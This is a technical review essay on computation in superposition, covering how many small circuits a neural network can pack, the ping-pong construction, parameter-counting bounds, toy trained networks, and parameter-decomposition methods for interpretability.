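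The reader who proposed the changes to the indicators then tried to avoid noise altogether. *Ping pong computation in superposition* describes a network that does this when exactly one circuit is active. It runs D²/d² circuits without any error, but needs some extra width and a few extra layers.

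## Exact packing with one active circuit, and the limit set by counting parameters

The network in *Ping pong computation in superposition*, which Alex Gibson posted two weeks after the report on the rotation test, avoids noise by running only one circuit at a time. It also holds nearly as many circuits as its weights can specify.

### How the activity bounces between two blocks

Gibson divides a layer of D neurons into D/d blocks of d neurons, so that each block can hold the activations of one circuit. Each circuit gets an ordered pair of blocks (i, j), and its input starts in block i. The circuit's first layer of weights carries the activations to block j in the next layer of the large network, its second layer carries them back to block i, and so on. Programmers use a similar technique, ping-pong buffers, in which data move back and forth between two areas of memory.

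There are (D/d)² ordered pairs, including those in which i and j are the same block, so the network holds

T = D²/d² circuits.

The weights between two consecutive layers form a d × d grid of squares, one for each combination of sending and receiving block. Each circuit uses one square per layer, and no two circuits share a square. The dedicated layout uses only the squares on the diagonal of this grid, while the ping-pong network uses all of them.

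Block i sends its activations to every block in the next layer, so blocks other than block j receive the input as some other circuit would process it. To prevent these blocks from activating, each layer has extra neurons that hold a code for i and j. The code for j adds a large negative bias to every block except block j. If this bias is larger in magnitude than any input the weights can produce, the ReLUs in those blocks output exactly zero. The code for i supplies the d biases of the active circuit, so each circuit has its own biases, whereas in the rotation test all circuits that shared a large neuron had to have the same bias.

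For example, three blocks of one neuron each can hold nine one-neuron circuits. Suppose circuit (1, 3) first computes y = ReLU(3x − 1) and then ReLU(2y − 4). For x = 2, the results should be 5 and then 6. The weights from neuron 1 to the three neurons of the next layer are 2, −1 and 3, so those neurons receive 4, −2 and 6. The code adds a bias of −100 to the first two and −1 to the third, and the ReLUs output 0, 0 and 5. In the next step, neuron 3 sends its 5 to all three neurons, and the code silences neurons 2 and 3. Neuron 1 outputs ReLU(2 × 5 − 4) = 6. With the code (1, 2), the same input would go to neuron 2 through the weight −1, which belongs to a different circuit.

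### Width, depth and a test

The simplest code is one-hot, with one neuron per block and only the chosen block's neuron on. Two such codes take 2D/d neurons. The code that silences blocks can be much shorter, because ⌈log₂(D/d)⌉ neurons can hold a block's number in binary. A weighted sum then gives each block a negative bias proportional to how many binary digits of its own number differ from the code. The code that supplies the biases has to stay one-hot, because the D/d lists of biases it selects from can be entirely unrelated, and weighted sums of a few binary digits can't produce that many independent lists.

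The two blocks swap roles at every layer, so the network converts one code to binary and the other to one-hot each time. The total width is

D + D/d + ⌈log₂(D/d)⌉.

The network needs L + 2 layers for circuits with L layers. The input arrives at a fixed place and the output must end up at a fixed place, so one extra layer moves the input into the right block and another moves the result out. Most of the weights in these two layers go unused. Gibson thought this would be hard to avoid and asked readers for ways around it, even impractical ones.

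Gibson tested a similar network with D = 1,024 and d = 8, which has 128 blocks and holds 16,384 circuits with random weights. It used one-hot codes for both blocks and was 1,280 neurons wide. Binary codes would reduce the width to 1,159 neurons, which could hold only 144 circuits if each circuit had its own neurons. The test circuits had a single layer, which Gibson considers sufficient because the output has the same format as the input and can go straight into another layer.

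At the width of the rotation test, a ping-pong network could hold 39,204 four-neuron circuits without error, compared with the 557 in the test.

### Why Gibson wanted zero error, and why only one circuit can run

Gibson avoids noise because neural networks have "terrible" Lipschitz constants. A Lipschitz constant is the greatest factor by which a function can enlarge the distance between two inputs. If each of ten layers can double a small error, the whole network can multiply it by 1,024. An exact construction needs no estimate of how errors grow.

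The method doesn't extend directly to two active circuits. Suppose circuits (i, j) and (k, l) run together, with inputs x and y. Blocks i and k both send activations, and blocks j and l both have to stay open. Block j then receives the correct signal from block i, but it also receives y through the weights of a third circuit, (k, j). This unwanted signal is as large as the correct one. The combined one-hot codes also don't determine which circuits are active, because (i, l) and (k, j) would produce the same combination.

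One could place z ping-pong networks side by side, each with width D/z, and run one active circuit in each. Each network would have to store all T circuits, so T could be at most about D²/(z²d²), the same as in the corrected construction. There would be no interference, but the design would need a way to send each active circuit's input and code to a different network. Gibson suggests only that the ping-pong network's method of suppressing error may also be useful for larger z.

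### Counting what the weights can specify

No construction can hold many more than D²/d² circuits if their weights are unrelated. Suppose that every weight, in the circuits and in the large network, has b bits. T circuits with d² weights per layer can then differ in 2 to the power of bTd² ways per layer. The large network has D² weights per layer, and these have 2 to the power of bD² possible settings. Each setting produces only one behaviour, so if the large network is to have a setting for every collection of T circuits, D² must be at least Td². This gives

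T ≤ D²/d².

The argument needs a fixed precision, since a single weight with unlimited digits could encode any number of circuits. It also assumes that different weights produce different behaviour, which is not quite true. For example, reordering the neurons in a hidden layer of eight gives 8! = 40,320 equivalent versions of a circuit, but this saves only about 15 of the 576 bits that 64 weights and eight biases take up at 8 bits each.

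Gibson made a similar count for the ping-pong network, including biases and the two extra layers. For large D, the limit is about

(D²/d²) · (1 + 1/d) · (L + 2)/L.

Counting parameters exactly gives the 1,159-neuron network a limit of about 18,700 circuits if they are very deep. The network holds 16,384, which is 88 per cent of that limit. For single-layer circuits, the two extra layers triple the number of weights available and raise the limit to about 56,000.

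The counting limit does not depend on z, whereas the capacity of the corrected construction falls with the square of z. We cannot tell from counting parameters whether a better method could hold more circuits when several are active. We also cannot tell from it whether training uses all the bits in the weights, though researchers have measured this in a small memorising network.

### The Adler and Shavit bound

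Adler and Shavit used a counting argument of this kind to prove their limit on the number of features a network can compute. In their task, a network computes G AND gates, each on a specified pair of inputs, and outputs the results in a specified order. A single architecture must be able to perform every such task, with only its parameters changing. For almost all tasks in the family that the proof uses, describing the parameters requires on the order of G log G bits.

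The proof fixes the G pairs and varies only the order of the outputs, which gives G! tasks. A sender can represent each of G! possible messages by a different order, and send a message by transmitting parameters that make the network use its order. The receiver runs the network on G inputs, one for each pair, with only the two members of that pair switched on. The output that comes on each time reveals the order, and thus the message. If parameters shorter than log₂(G!) bits were enough for most orders, this method would compress arbitrary messages, which is impossible. For large G, log₂(G!) is close to G log₂ G.

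A million gates, for example, require about 18.5 million bits. At 8 bits per weight, that is 2.3 million weights, or a layer of about 1,520 neurons if the network has one square weight matrix. The proof makes no assumption about activation functions or how neurons are connected. It also holds if the network is wrong on a fixed fraction of the G inputs, as long as that fraction is below half. In that case, the sender uses only orders that differ from each other on more than twice that fraction of the inputs, and the receiver picks the order that best matches the observed outputs.

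For networks with a constant number of square layers and bits per weight, the width must be at least of order √(G log G). Adler and Shavit's own construction comes close, at order √G · log G. In its simplest form, each gate has a random set of neurons, and each active input to the gate adds 1 to every neuron in the set. A bias of −1 leaves a neuron on only if both inputs are on. The network averages over the set to reduce noise from overlapping sets, then rounds the result to 0 or 1. The construction is exact with two inputs active at once, so when every value is 0 or 1, zero error does not require a single active input.

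The bound applies to a whole family of functions, so a single member can need far fewer neurons. Hänni and colleagues compute the AND of every pair among m inputs with about m^(2/3) neurons. This is roughly the cube root of the number of gates, whereas the bound for the family is above the square root of that number. Their network performs one fixed task, so its parameters don't have to specify which task from a large family to perform.

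Much of the bound depends on the fixed order of the outputs. If the order doesn't matter, the parameters have to specify only which pairs the network computes. Adler and Shavit show that this takes at least on the order of G bits if G is no more than half the number of possible pairs, even when the network makes some errors. If the network computes all the pairs, there is only one possible set, so the counting argument gives a lower bound of zero bits.

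The limit of D²/d² circuits applies to a design that must be able to hold any T circuits, so it may be too low for a more restricted family. The rotation circuits, for example, each have 16 weights per layer but differ only in one angle. Counting 16 weights for each would limit a network of 1,000 neurons to 62,500 circuits, but its million weights could specify far more than 62,500 angles.

Although a trained language model is also a single function, Adler and Shavit argue that their bound applies to the architecture before training, which must be able to learn many different functions. They sketch an extension that involves training the same architecture on differently shuffled versions of a text with r words. If each version produced a clearly different function, which they do not prove, the parameters would need on the order of r log r bits.

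### A network that emulates any circuit

In the comments under *Ping pong computation in superposition*, one participant described a network whose size does not depend on T. The packing problem lets the designer choose a fixed linear map that carries the circuits' inputs into the large network. For each circuit, this map can output a different list of zeros and ones, multiplied by the sum of that circuit's inputs. If the sum always stays above some positive value when the circuit is active, a layer of ReLUs can turn the result back into zeros and ones. These bits can encode all the circuit's weights, and the rest of the network can be a general emulator that uses them to run the circuit on its input.

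Describing a circuit with ten layers of eight neurons and 8-bit weights and biases takes 5,760 bits. An emulator large enough to hold those bits and do the arithmetic could run any circuit of this size. This doesn't contradict the counting argument, because the input map now stores the information about the circuits, using 5,760 bits for each. The participant called the construction "pretty silly" because a real network would have to store those bits somewhere. The other participant agreed that it was a good argument against defining the problem this way.

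A fair definition therefore has to limit how much information the input contains about the circuit. The first participant suggested a fixed format in which the input is followed by a binary code of about log₂ T bits, just enough to tell the circuits apart. The ping-pong network can meet this condition, because 14 bits, seven for each block, identify each of its 16,384 circuits. The rule works only while T is much smaller than the number of possible circuits, because if the network had to hold every possible circuit, log₂ T bits would be enough to describe a circuit in full.

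The second participant proposed considering only circuits that are very deep relative to the width of the network, so that a description would not fit, but called this "a hacky fix". At 8 bits per parameter, a three-layer circuit with eight neurons per layer takes 1,728 bits, which is too many for 1,159 neurons that hold one bit each but would fit if each neuron held two. According to Shi and colleagues, a neuron holds at most log₂(1 + 2R/δ) bits if activations lie between −R and R and the network can distinguish values δ apart. With unlimited precision there is no limit, so a fair definition must fix the precision of both the activations and the weights.

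The packing problem also requires a separate readout for each circuit, but the ping-pong network puts every circuit's output on the same d neurons, and only the code identifies which circuit produced it. The network therefore solves an easier problem than the corrected construction does, even apart from running only one circuit at a time.

### Few expected errors and no errors at all

Gibson would also accept a network that works perfectly with some probability and otherwise fails completely. This standard may be easier to meet than a low expected number of errors. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, calculated the difference between the two standards for AND gates. They store m features, each either on or off, along random directions in a vector of width D, and switch on k of them at random. For every pair of features, a separate unit adds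 the readings of the two features and compares the sum with a threshold. Without interference the sum is 0, 1 or 2, so the obvious threshold is 1.5. D is only the width of the stored vector, and every gate has its own unit, so the results don't show whether the gates could be computed with fewer neurons.

The required width depends on what counts as success. These are the results for large networks in which log k is much smaller than log m:

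| Requirement | Width with threshold 1.5 | Width with the best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The fraction of wrong outputs tends to zero | much larger than k | much larger than k |
| A typical input produces no wrong output | 8k ln m | 2k ln m |
| The expected number of wrong outputs tends to zero | 16k ln m | 4k ln m |
| No input produces a wrong output | of order k² ln m | not determined |

Moving the threshold above 1.5 helps because inactive features far outnumber active ones. The most extreme stray readings therefore come from inactive features, and gates with one active input need more protection than gates with two.

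Keeping the expected number of errors low requires twice the width needed for no errors on a typical input, because the gates share their readings. An active feature with an unusually high reading can push its gates with many inactive features over the threshold at once. This happens rarely, but it produces so many errors that it dominates the average. In one simulation with 1,024 active features, none of the 4,096 random trials had an error, although the expected number of errors was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹.

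That simulation used 1,024⁶⁴ features, far more than any real network could have. The difference is much smaller at ordinary sizes. For ten active features out of a million and a threshold of 1.5, the formulas that keep the log k terms give a width of about 2,190 for no errors on a typical input and 2,580 for a low expected number of errors. With the best threshold, the widths are about 1,370 and 1,520. These widths are rough because the formulas are exact only in the limit of large k and m.

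The fraction of wrong outputs is a much weaker measure than either of these. In another simulation, with 1,024 active features out of about 10¹², the expected fraction was 7 × 10⁻²², but 85 per cent of trials had at least one wrong output. Li and colleagues point out that a loss averaged over all the gates, which might be used to judge a trained network, measures only this fraction.

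## What small trained networks learn to do

In all the constructions so far, researchers chose the weights. Training instead starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to reduce a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are. Even if weights that pack many circuits exist, training may not reach them, and Shi and colleagues note that none of the formal constructions guarantees that training will find them. Several researchers have therefore trained small networks on tasks with more functions than neurons and examined the weights. The results depend heavily on the loss, and probably also on whether the inputs are noisy.

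### Every pairwise AND of 100 inputs

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, used the task for which Hänni and colleagues had designed their logic gates. The network receives 100 inputs, each 0 or 1, and has to output the AND of each of the 4,950 pairs. The main network had a single hidden layer of 1,000 neurons. A second set of about ten million trained weights read the answers from these neurons. Newgas made this readout large so that neurons would be the only scarce resource.

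Exactly three inputs were on at a time. Three pairs then have both inputs on, 291 have one on, and 4,656 have none, so a network that always answered 0 would be wrong on only three of the 4,950 pairs. To prevent the network from learning this answer, Newgas weighted the squared errors so that the three kinds of pair counted equally. Training also included weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

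In the construction by Hänni and colleagues, each neuron connects to a small random subset of the inputs, but in the trained network, every neuron connected to every input and contributed to every output. Each neuron used only two different weights, typically 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, with no visible pattern in which inputs got which weight.

This arrangement can compute an AND because any two inputs divide the neurons into four groups. The table gives the activation of a neuron in each group when the bias is 0.05 and all other inputs are off.

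| First and second input | A: weights 0.1 and 0.1 | B: 0.1 and −0.25 | C: −0.25 and 0.1 | D: −0.25 and −0.25 | 4(A − B − C + D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is the AND of the two inputs. Other active inputs add noise to every neuron, but the readout averages over all the neurons in a group, which removes much of this noise. With different readout weights, the same neurons would compute any other logical function of two inputs.

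Newgas explains the dense connections with an estimate of the noise. In the sparse construction, only neurons connected to both inputs of a pair help to compute its AND. If each neuron connected to 5 per cent of the inputs, that would be two or three neurons out of 1,000. In the dense network all 1,000 help, and although each is noisier, their average is more accurate as long as few inputs are on. With k active inputs out of m and D neurons, the variance of the readout is of order k²/D for the dense network and k/(√D · log² m) for the sparse one. Hänni and colleagues instead wanted to limit the interference on each neuron, which made it possible to prove a bound. Weight decay also favours dense solutions, because it penalises many small weights less than a few large ones.

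The estimate applies to very wide networks, and the experiment was too small to test it. The sparse construction connects a neuron to each input with probability log² m/√D. With natural logarithms and a constant of 1, this probability is 0.67 for 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, so each neuron would connect to most of the inputs.

Newgas found the same pattern of weights at nearly every network width tried. Even when the network had enough neurons to give each pair of inputs its own, it spread every AND over all the neurons. The pattern broke down when about ten or more inputs were on, especially in networks with 100 neurons or fewer. Some of these networks added the two inputs and multiplied the sum by 0.4. In others, the first layer hardly changed from its random starting values.

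Random first-layer weights are nearly good enough. In *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, an earlier account of the work, Newgas froze the first layer at random weights and trained only the readout, which raised the loss by at most a constant factor. Hänni and colleagues had already shown that suitable random layers make all pairwise ANDs readable. Shi and colleagues warn that a successful readout is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned to compute something or uses the result. Training contributed mostly the readout here, whereas the packing problem mainly concerns the layers before it.

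### Noise on the inputs

Linsefors had predicted sparse connections because a connection that passes a signal also passes noise. Newgas's inputs were clean, so the network had no noise from earlier layers to filter out. Newgas lists noisy inputs among the things still to try.

Linsefors first trained networks with one layer of computation on clean inputs, and the circuits did not connect sparsely to the neurons. When she added noise to the inputs, to imitate the conditions in a later layer of a deep network, each circuit connected to only a few neurons. This matches the prediction from her argument, and it suggests that training produced no other way for an MLP to filter out the noise.

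She describes the experiment as unfinished and now thinks she used the wrong loss. Trained with squared error, the networks readily put two circuits in the same neurons and did little to separate them, which she doesn't count as computation in superposition. She still considers the result weak evidence for the prediction, because she thinks the networks had to stop noise from growing in either case.

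### Squared errors and fourth powers

The loss made a much clearer difference in an experiment from July 2026. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons and no biases to compute 100 functions, one ReLU(xᵢ) for each input xᵢ. Each input is zero 98 per cent of the time and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1, so on average two of the 100 inputs are active. An earlier version had seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons, but Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found that this advantage came from a linear term that the architecture mixed into the target. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the connection that caused the mixing.

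With the usual squared error, the network learned 50 of the functions perfectly and ignored the other 50, which is the dedicated layout. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 had the same effect as 4, and the results hardly varied over ten training runs each.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim chose the fourth power because it penalises large errors more heavily. The squares of one error of 1 add up to the same total as the squares of sixteen errors of 1/4, but the fourth powers add up to 1 for the large error and only 1/16 for the small ones. Ignoring a function causes a few large errors, whereas sharing neurons causes many small ones.

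For inputs with one active feature, sharing can't reduce the squared error. Setting each of the 100 inputs to 1 in turn and writing the outputs as columns gives a 100 × 100 table. The correct table has 1s on the diagonal and 0s everywhere else. Because all the information passes through 50 neurons without biases, the network's table has a rank of at most 50, which means that every column is a weighted sum of the same 50 columns. By a standard theorem of linear algebra, the squared errors in such a table add up to at least 50. A network that ignores 50 functions makes exactly 50 errors of size 1, so it already reaches this minimum.

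The network trained to minimize the fourth power of the error has a higher squared error than ignoring half the functions would give. When one input is active, its output averages about 0.81 of the correct value, and a table of rank 50 with that average on the diagonal must have squared errors that sum to at least 69. Measured by fourth powers, ignoring half the functions is worse, with a loss about 28 times the trained network's. Squared error is a common choice in these experiments, so a network that fails to compute in superposition when trained on it may still be able to with a different loss.

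In the learned solution, each input connects with weights of about 0.34 to a set of five to seven neurons, called its code, and with weights of about −0.02 to the other neurons. A positive input switches on the neurons in its code, and the ReLUs of the others stay at zero. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codes. The output weights are close to the pseudoinverse of the input weights, the matrix that comes nearest to undoing them, so the network reads each function from roughly the same neurons that its input switched on. Some of each signal leaks into the outputs of inactive functions that share neurons with it. Scaling all the outputs down keeps this leakage small but makes the outputs too small.

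To test this description, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activations that one input had produced and moved them to the neurons in another input's code. For every pair of inputs with codes of equal length, the largest output was then that of the second input. They also replaced all the weights with a formula with only three adjustable numbers: one weight for neurons in the code, one for the rest, and a scale for the output. The loss was 1.13 times the original with the trained network's codes and, at best, 1.12 times with codes they designed themselves. It was at least 1.67 times the original when they did not first reduce the overlaps between the codes they designed. The exact choice of neurons therefore matters little as long as no two codes share many neurons.

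This is close to the layout of the corrected construction, and the bound from that construction also fits. If no two sets may share more than one neuron, 50 neurons allow at most 122 sets of five but only 81 sets of six, so 100 functions can have at most five neurons each. The best designed codes used five neurons, and the trained ones averaged 5.5. The match could be a coincidence, since nothing strictly limited the trained codes to one shared neuron per pair.

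This network has no earlier layers to bring in noise. Its connections are sparse because of the loss, which is the fourth power of the error. The largest overlaps between codes dominate this loss, and short codes make large overlaps easier to avoid. Sparse connections can therefore have at least two causes, noisy inputs and a loss that weights large errors heavily.

A larger version with 1,000 functions and 500 neurons also spread its errors evenly, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did not check whether it used the same kind of code. Both versions handle twice as many functions as they could with one dedicated neuron per function, and each "circuit" is a single neuron.

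### A learned Bloom filter

In 2026, Gibson, who had designed the ping-pong network, trained a network that also learned sparse codes, but with a different task and loss. The input is a mixture of k tokens, drawn at random from a vocabulary much larger than the width of the network and combined in random proportions. The network has to output a probability of 1/k for each of these tokens and zero for all others, whatever their proportions. It has one layer of ReLUs, and the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

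The trained network works much like a Bloom filter, a method for storing a set in very little memory. Every possible item has a hash, which is a fixed random group of positions in a row of bits. The filter stores a set by switching on the bits at all the positions in its members' hashes. It looks up an item by checking whether the bits at all of that item's positions are on. Members always pass this check. Other items pass only if the members' hashes happen to cover all their positions, which is called a false positive.

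In Gibson's network, the weights for each token fall into two clusters that define its hash. The input is the sum of the k tokens' hashes. It is larger at some positions than at others because the proportions are random and some hashes overlap. The ReLU layer evens out these differences, giving nearly the same value to every position in any of the k hashes. The output for a token then depends on how many positions in its hash are on, and a token missing even one gets a much lower probability.

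Such a system rarely makes errors, but when it does, it scores a wrong answer as highly as a right one. On most inputs, Gibson's network gave nearly equal probabilities to the right tokens, but occasionally it gave a wrong token an equal share. In the case Gibson examined, the other hashes completely covered the wrong token's hash.

The chance of a false positive falls very fast as the network gets wider. With ten tokens in the input, 200 positions, and 14 positions in each hash, the ten hashes together cover about half of the positions. A wrong token passes only if all 14 of its positions are covered, which happens about once in 10,000 cases. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, that gives about one false positive per input. If both the number of positions and the length of the hashes double, about half of the positions are still covered, but a wrong token needs 28 matches. Its chance of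 passing falls to about one in 100 million, so only about one input in 10,000 has a false positive. For features stored along random directions, doubling the width only halves the squared interference. In general, the width a Bloom filter needs grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error, while storage along random directions needs a width that grows with a power of 1/ε.

Gibson had been willing to accept errors of this kind in a packed network, and the task resembles one part of the packing problem. In the hand-coded rotation test, the packed network failed when it no longer correctly represented which circuits were on. A layer that turns uneven signals into clean on-or-off values could help with that, but not with the rest of a circuit's activations. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that Gibson's network gives a fixed output for each active input regardless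 of its size, and that most circuits have to pass on the size as well. Gibson does not claim to fully explain the trained network, whose probabilities are more even than the Bloom filter account predicts, and has no evidence that language models use this method.

### A cancellation trick

A network can also handle more facts than it has neurons without using superposition. In another experiment, a network with one layer of six neurons took a first name and a last name as inputs and had to detect whether they belonged to one of eight famous athletes.

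The two researchers who ran the experiment first worked out a solution by hand. Each neuron covers four athletes and switches on if it receives a first name and a last name from among those four. Three neurons cover each athlete, so "Peyton Manning" switches on all three of his. The false combination "Peyton Ruth" switches on only two, because Babe Ruth and Peyton Manning share two neurons. The output is positive only when three neurons are on. The number of neurons grows with the logarithm of the number of athletes, and 12 are enough for 64.

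The trained network used this method in only a couple of its neurons. Most of the others worked in pairs, using a method the researchers had not expected. Every first name has a score, and the matching last name has the opposite score, so the scores of a correct full name add up to zero. If Babe has 1 and Ruth −1, and Peyton has 2 and Manning −2, then "Peyton Ruth" gives 2 − 1 = 1. One neuron computes ReLU(total) and its partner computes ReLU(−total), so one of them switches on whenever the total isn't zero, and that counts against the name.

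Two neurons can recognise any number of pairs in this way, as long as no name belongs to two pairs and the weights are precise enough to keep the scores apart. But both neurons are at zero for every famous athlete, so a later layer could not use them to identify the athlete, and the solution lacks the separate readouts that the packing problem requires. The researchers expect that networks that need the athlete's identity later, for example to recall the sport, would have to rely more on the first method.

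Counting functions and neurons is therefore not enough to show that a network computes in superposition. Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion from theory. If features do not have to lie along fixed directions, a vector with 2k entries can encode the ANDs of all pairs among any number of features, as long as at most k features are on. They want anyone who claims that a layer computes in superposition to state which standard of accuracy it meets.

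### How much a trained weight can hold

The limit of D²/d² circuits came from counting the bits in the weights and assumed the large network can use every bit. *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* (April 2025) measured how many bits a small trained network uses. The network received two tokens, each with m possible values, and had to output the matching entry in an m × m table of random zeros and ones. Random bits have no pattern, so the network could only memorise them. It had one layer of ReLUs and was trained with cross-entropy loss, which penalises a network for giving the correct answer a low probability.

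The loss reached zero once the network had about m²/2 parameters, or one for every two bits in the table. A table with 100 rows and columns would take about 5,000 parameters. The best solution the author could construct by hand stored 1.58 bits per parameter, the information in a choice between three values.

The author could not fully explain how the trained network did better, but thinks that the basic principle is the same as in a hand-made example with two neurons and this table:

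| | Second token 1 | Second token 2 | Second token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First token 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First token 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

One neuron switches on when each token is 1 or 3, which covers the four corners. The other switches on when the first token is 1 or 2 and the second is 2, which covers the table's other two 1s. Each neuron contributes a simple pattern, and the patterns add up to the table. In trained networks, though, the patterns can take any value, some are subtracted, and the solution is spread over all the neurons.

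If trained networks could store circuits at the same rate, a circuit whose weights need 8 bits each would use four of the large network's weights for each of its own. For four-neuron circuits in layers of 1,000 neurons, this would lower the counting limit from 62,500 to about 15,600. That is still 28 times the number in the rotation test, though nobody knows whether the rate for memorised bits applies to circuits with several layers.

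Part of the gap between hand-coded and trained networks comes from the readout. When Linsefors and Bushnaq kept the hand-coded input weights of their memorising networks and trained only the output weights, the advantage of fully trained networks fell from a factor of 9.7 to about 3.5. In the hand-coded networks, a particular set of inactive neurons identified the answer, while the fully trained networks seemed to use sets of active neurons.

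### From one layer to several

All the trained networks described so far have a single hidden layer, and their functions are far simpler than a circuit with its own weights and intermediate results. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability, points out that even the 2022 networks of Elhage and colleagues can be described as running circuits, since a network that stores a feature and recovers it with a ReLU runs a one-layer circuit that returns its input. By that standard, the newer experiments have moved from copying a number to computing its ReLU or combining two bits.

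Shi and colleagues mention two kinds of trained network that go a little further. Adler and others (2025) trained two-layer networks on logical formulas made up of pairwise ANDs. They used the signs of the learned weights to identify patterns that direct inputs towards particular outputs. Sharma and others (2026) trained recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every time step, to repeat each input after a fixed delay. During the delay, the network has to hold old inputs while new ones arrive. In the solutions they analysed, networks with two neurons kept five features with no delay, three with a delay of one step, two with a delay of two, and one with longer delays. Other training runs ended in different solutions, but these already show that keeping signals apart gets harder over several steps, even when the network only has to remember its inputs.

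The networks with one hidden layer and clean inputs had no propagation error, which begins in the second layer. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether training still produces superposition in networks with several layers, and whether anything like the correction layers of Hänni and colleagues would then appear. A test would probably need a much wider network than theirs. By Linsefors's estimate, the hand-coded construction needs D = 250d just to match dedicated neurons, and the network with 50 neurons and one-neuron circuits has D = 50d. Training may find better weights than the hand-coded ones, but if a deep network of that size used dedicated neurons, the reason could be that it was too narrow.

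## Do real language models consist of many sparse circuits?

If a language model works like the packing constructions, it would hold more small circuits than would fit if each had its own neurons. Counting parameters gives an upper limit of about one circuit per weight, for the smallest possible circuits. Only a few circuits would be active on any token. Each circuit would use a small share of the neurons in a layer, and its steps might be spread across several layers.

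In GPT-2 Small, for example, the residual stream has 768 dimensions and each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons. If every circuit needed four neurons and four stream dimensions, a layer could hold 192 circuits without superposition, because the number of stream dimensions would be the limit. The counting limit for a matrix of 768 × 3,072 weights is about 147,000 circuits. Researchers would have to find and count a real model's circuits to learn where it lies between these two numbers.

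### Why look in the weights

When a layer has more features than dimensions, the feature directions form what mathematicians call an overcomplete basis. The circuits' contributions to the weights should not be overcomplete in this way. In the packing constructions, the weights are a sum with one term for each circuit. There can't be more circuits than weights, so these terms can all be linearly independent, even if two circuits use some of the same weights.

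Different sets of circuits can add up to the same weights, which makes this question hard to answer. In the earlier example, two neurons hold three colours. For each colour, a 2 × 2 matrix can read the colour along its direction and write it back along the same direction. These three matrices add up to a matrix with 1.5 in both diagonal entries and 0 elsewhere, which is also the sum of two matrices, one for each neuron. The total therefore doesn't show whether the network has three circuits or two. The answer depends on which parts of the weights matter on actual inputs.

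Each of these small matrices has rank one, so it reads one direction of its input and writes to one direction of its output. Any matrix with 768 rows can be written as a sum of at most 768 rank-one matrices. A circuit with four neurons per layer adds at most four rank-one parts to each weight matrix, so if every circuit has its own neurons, the total number of parts never needs to exceed the width of the layer. In the hand-coded rotation test, by contrast, 557 circuits contributed up to 2,228 parts to a matrix with 1,000 rows. If a real model's matrix had more parts than rows, and the model used different parts on different inputs, that would be evidence of superposition.

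### How parameter decomposition works

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) sets three requirements for splitting a network into parts. The parts must add up to the original weights, the network must use as few of them as possible on any input, and each part must be as simple as possible. In the paper's method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, every part is a complete set of the network's weights, so a hundred parts take up a hundred times as much memory as the network. For each input, the method estimates how strongly each part affects the output, keeps only the parts with the largest estimated effects, and adjusts all the parts until the reduced network gives the same output as the original. The results are sensitive to the method's settings.

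*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a version that needs less compute. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one parts, and allows more parts than the matrix has rows so that they can describe circuits in superposition. For each input, an auxiliary network assigns every part a causal importance between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies each part by a random number between its importance and 1, so a part with importance 1 stays unchanged. Training adjusts the parts and the auxiliary network to keep the altered model's output close to the original's while making the total importance as small as possible.

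Removing unimportant parts at random is a stricter test than removing them all together. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) gives two reasons for using it. First, two parts may push the output in opposite directions by the same amount. Removing both has no effect, but removing either one alone changes the output, so both should count as important. Second, someone could invent a separate part for every training example that reproduces the model's answer to that example, and call all other parts unimportant. This would match every answer without explaining how the model works, but it fails when the parts for other examples are switched on at random.

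Random removals rarely include the worst combination, so the 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also uses an optimiser to search for the removals that change the output most. This search causes a problem when circuits are in superposition, because idle circuits add a little noise. If 100 idle circuits each contribute 0.01 with a random sign, the total is typically about 0.1. But if the optimiser removes only the negative contributions, the rest add up to about 0.5, and the idle circuits seem to matter. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore restrict the search so that it cannot tailor its choices to the noise on a single input.

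Another problem appeared in the ping-pong network. In a version with 64 circuits, groups of eight share the same sending or receiving neurons. Eight one-neuron circuits that start from the same neuron fill one column of the weight matrix, and a column is a rank-one matrix. One part is active whether or not the method splits the column, so a penalty on active parts does not favour splitting it. The method could then report eight parts where there are 64 circuits. To prevent this, VPD adds a penalty on parts that are active often. This penalty is about 10 per cent larger for one part active on 1,000 tokens than for two parts active on 500 tokens each, combined.

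### Tests on networks with known circuits

Both 2025 methods recovered known mechanisms in small test networks, including some in superposition, and the stochastic version did so more accurately. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) decomposes the effects of changing the weights rather than the weights themselves. For each input, the method calculates how a small change in each weight would move the model's output towards or away from its output for another, randomly chosen input. It then looks for a set of directions in weight space such that, for any input, a few of them nearly reproduce these effects.

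Chrisman and colleagues designed one of their test networks so that circuits share weights. It has ten inputs, five hidden neurons and ten outputs, and each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. A circuit here is the contribution of one input to all ten outputs. The method found ten directions, each clearly belonging to one input, and missed 6.4 per cent of the effects. The 100 coefficients they calculated from these directions correlated closely with the true ones (r² = 0.92).

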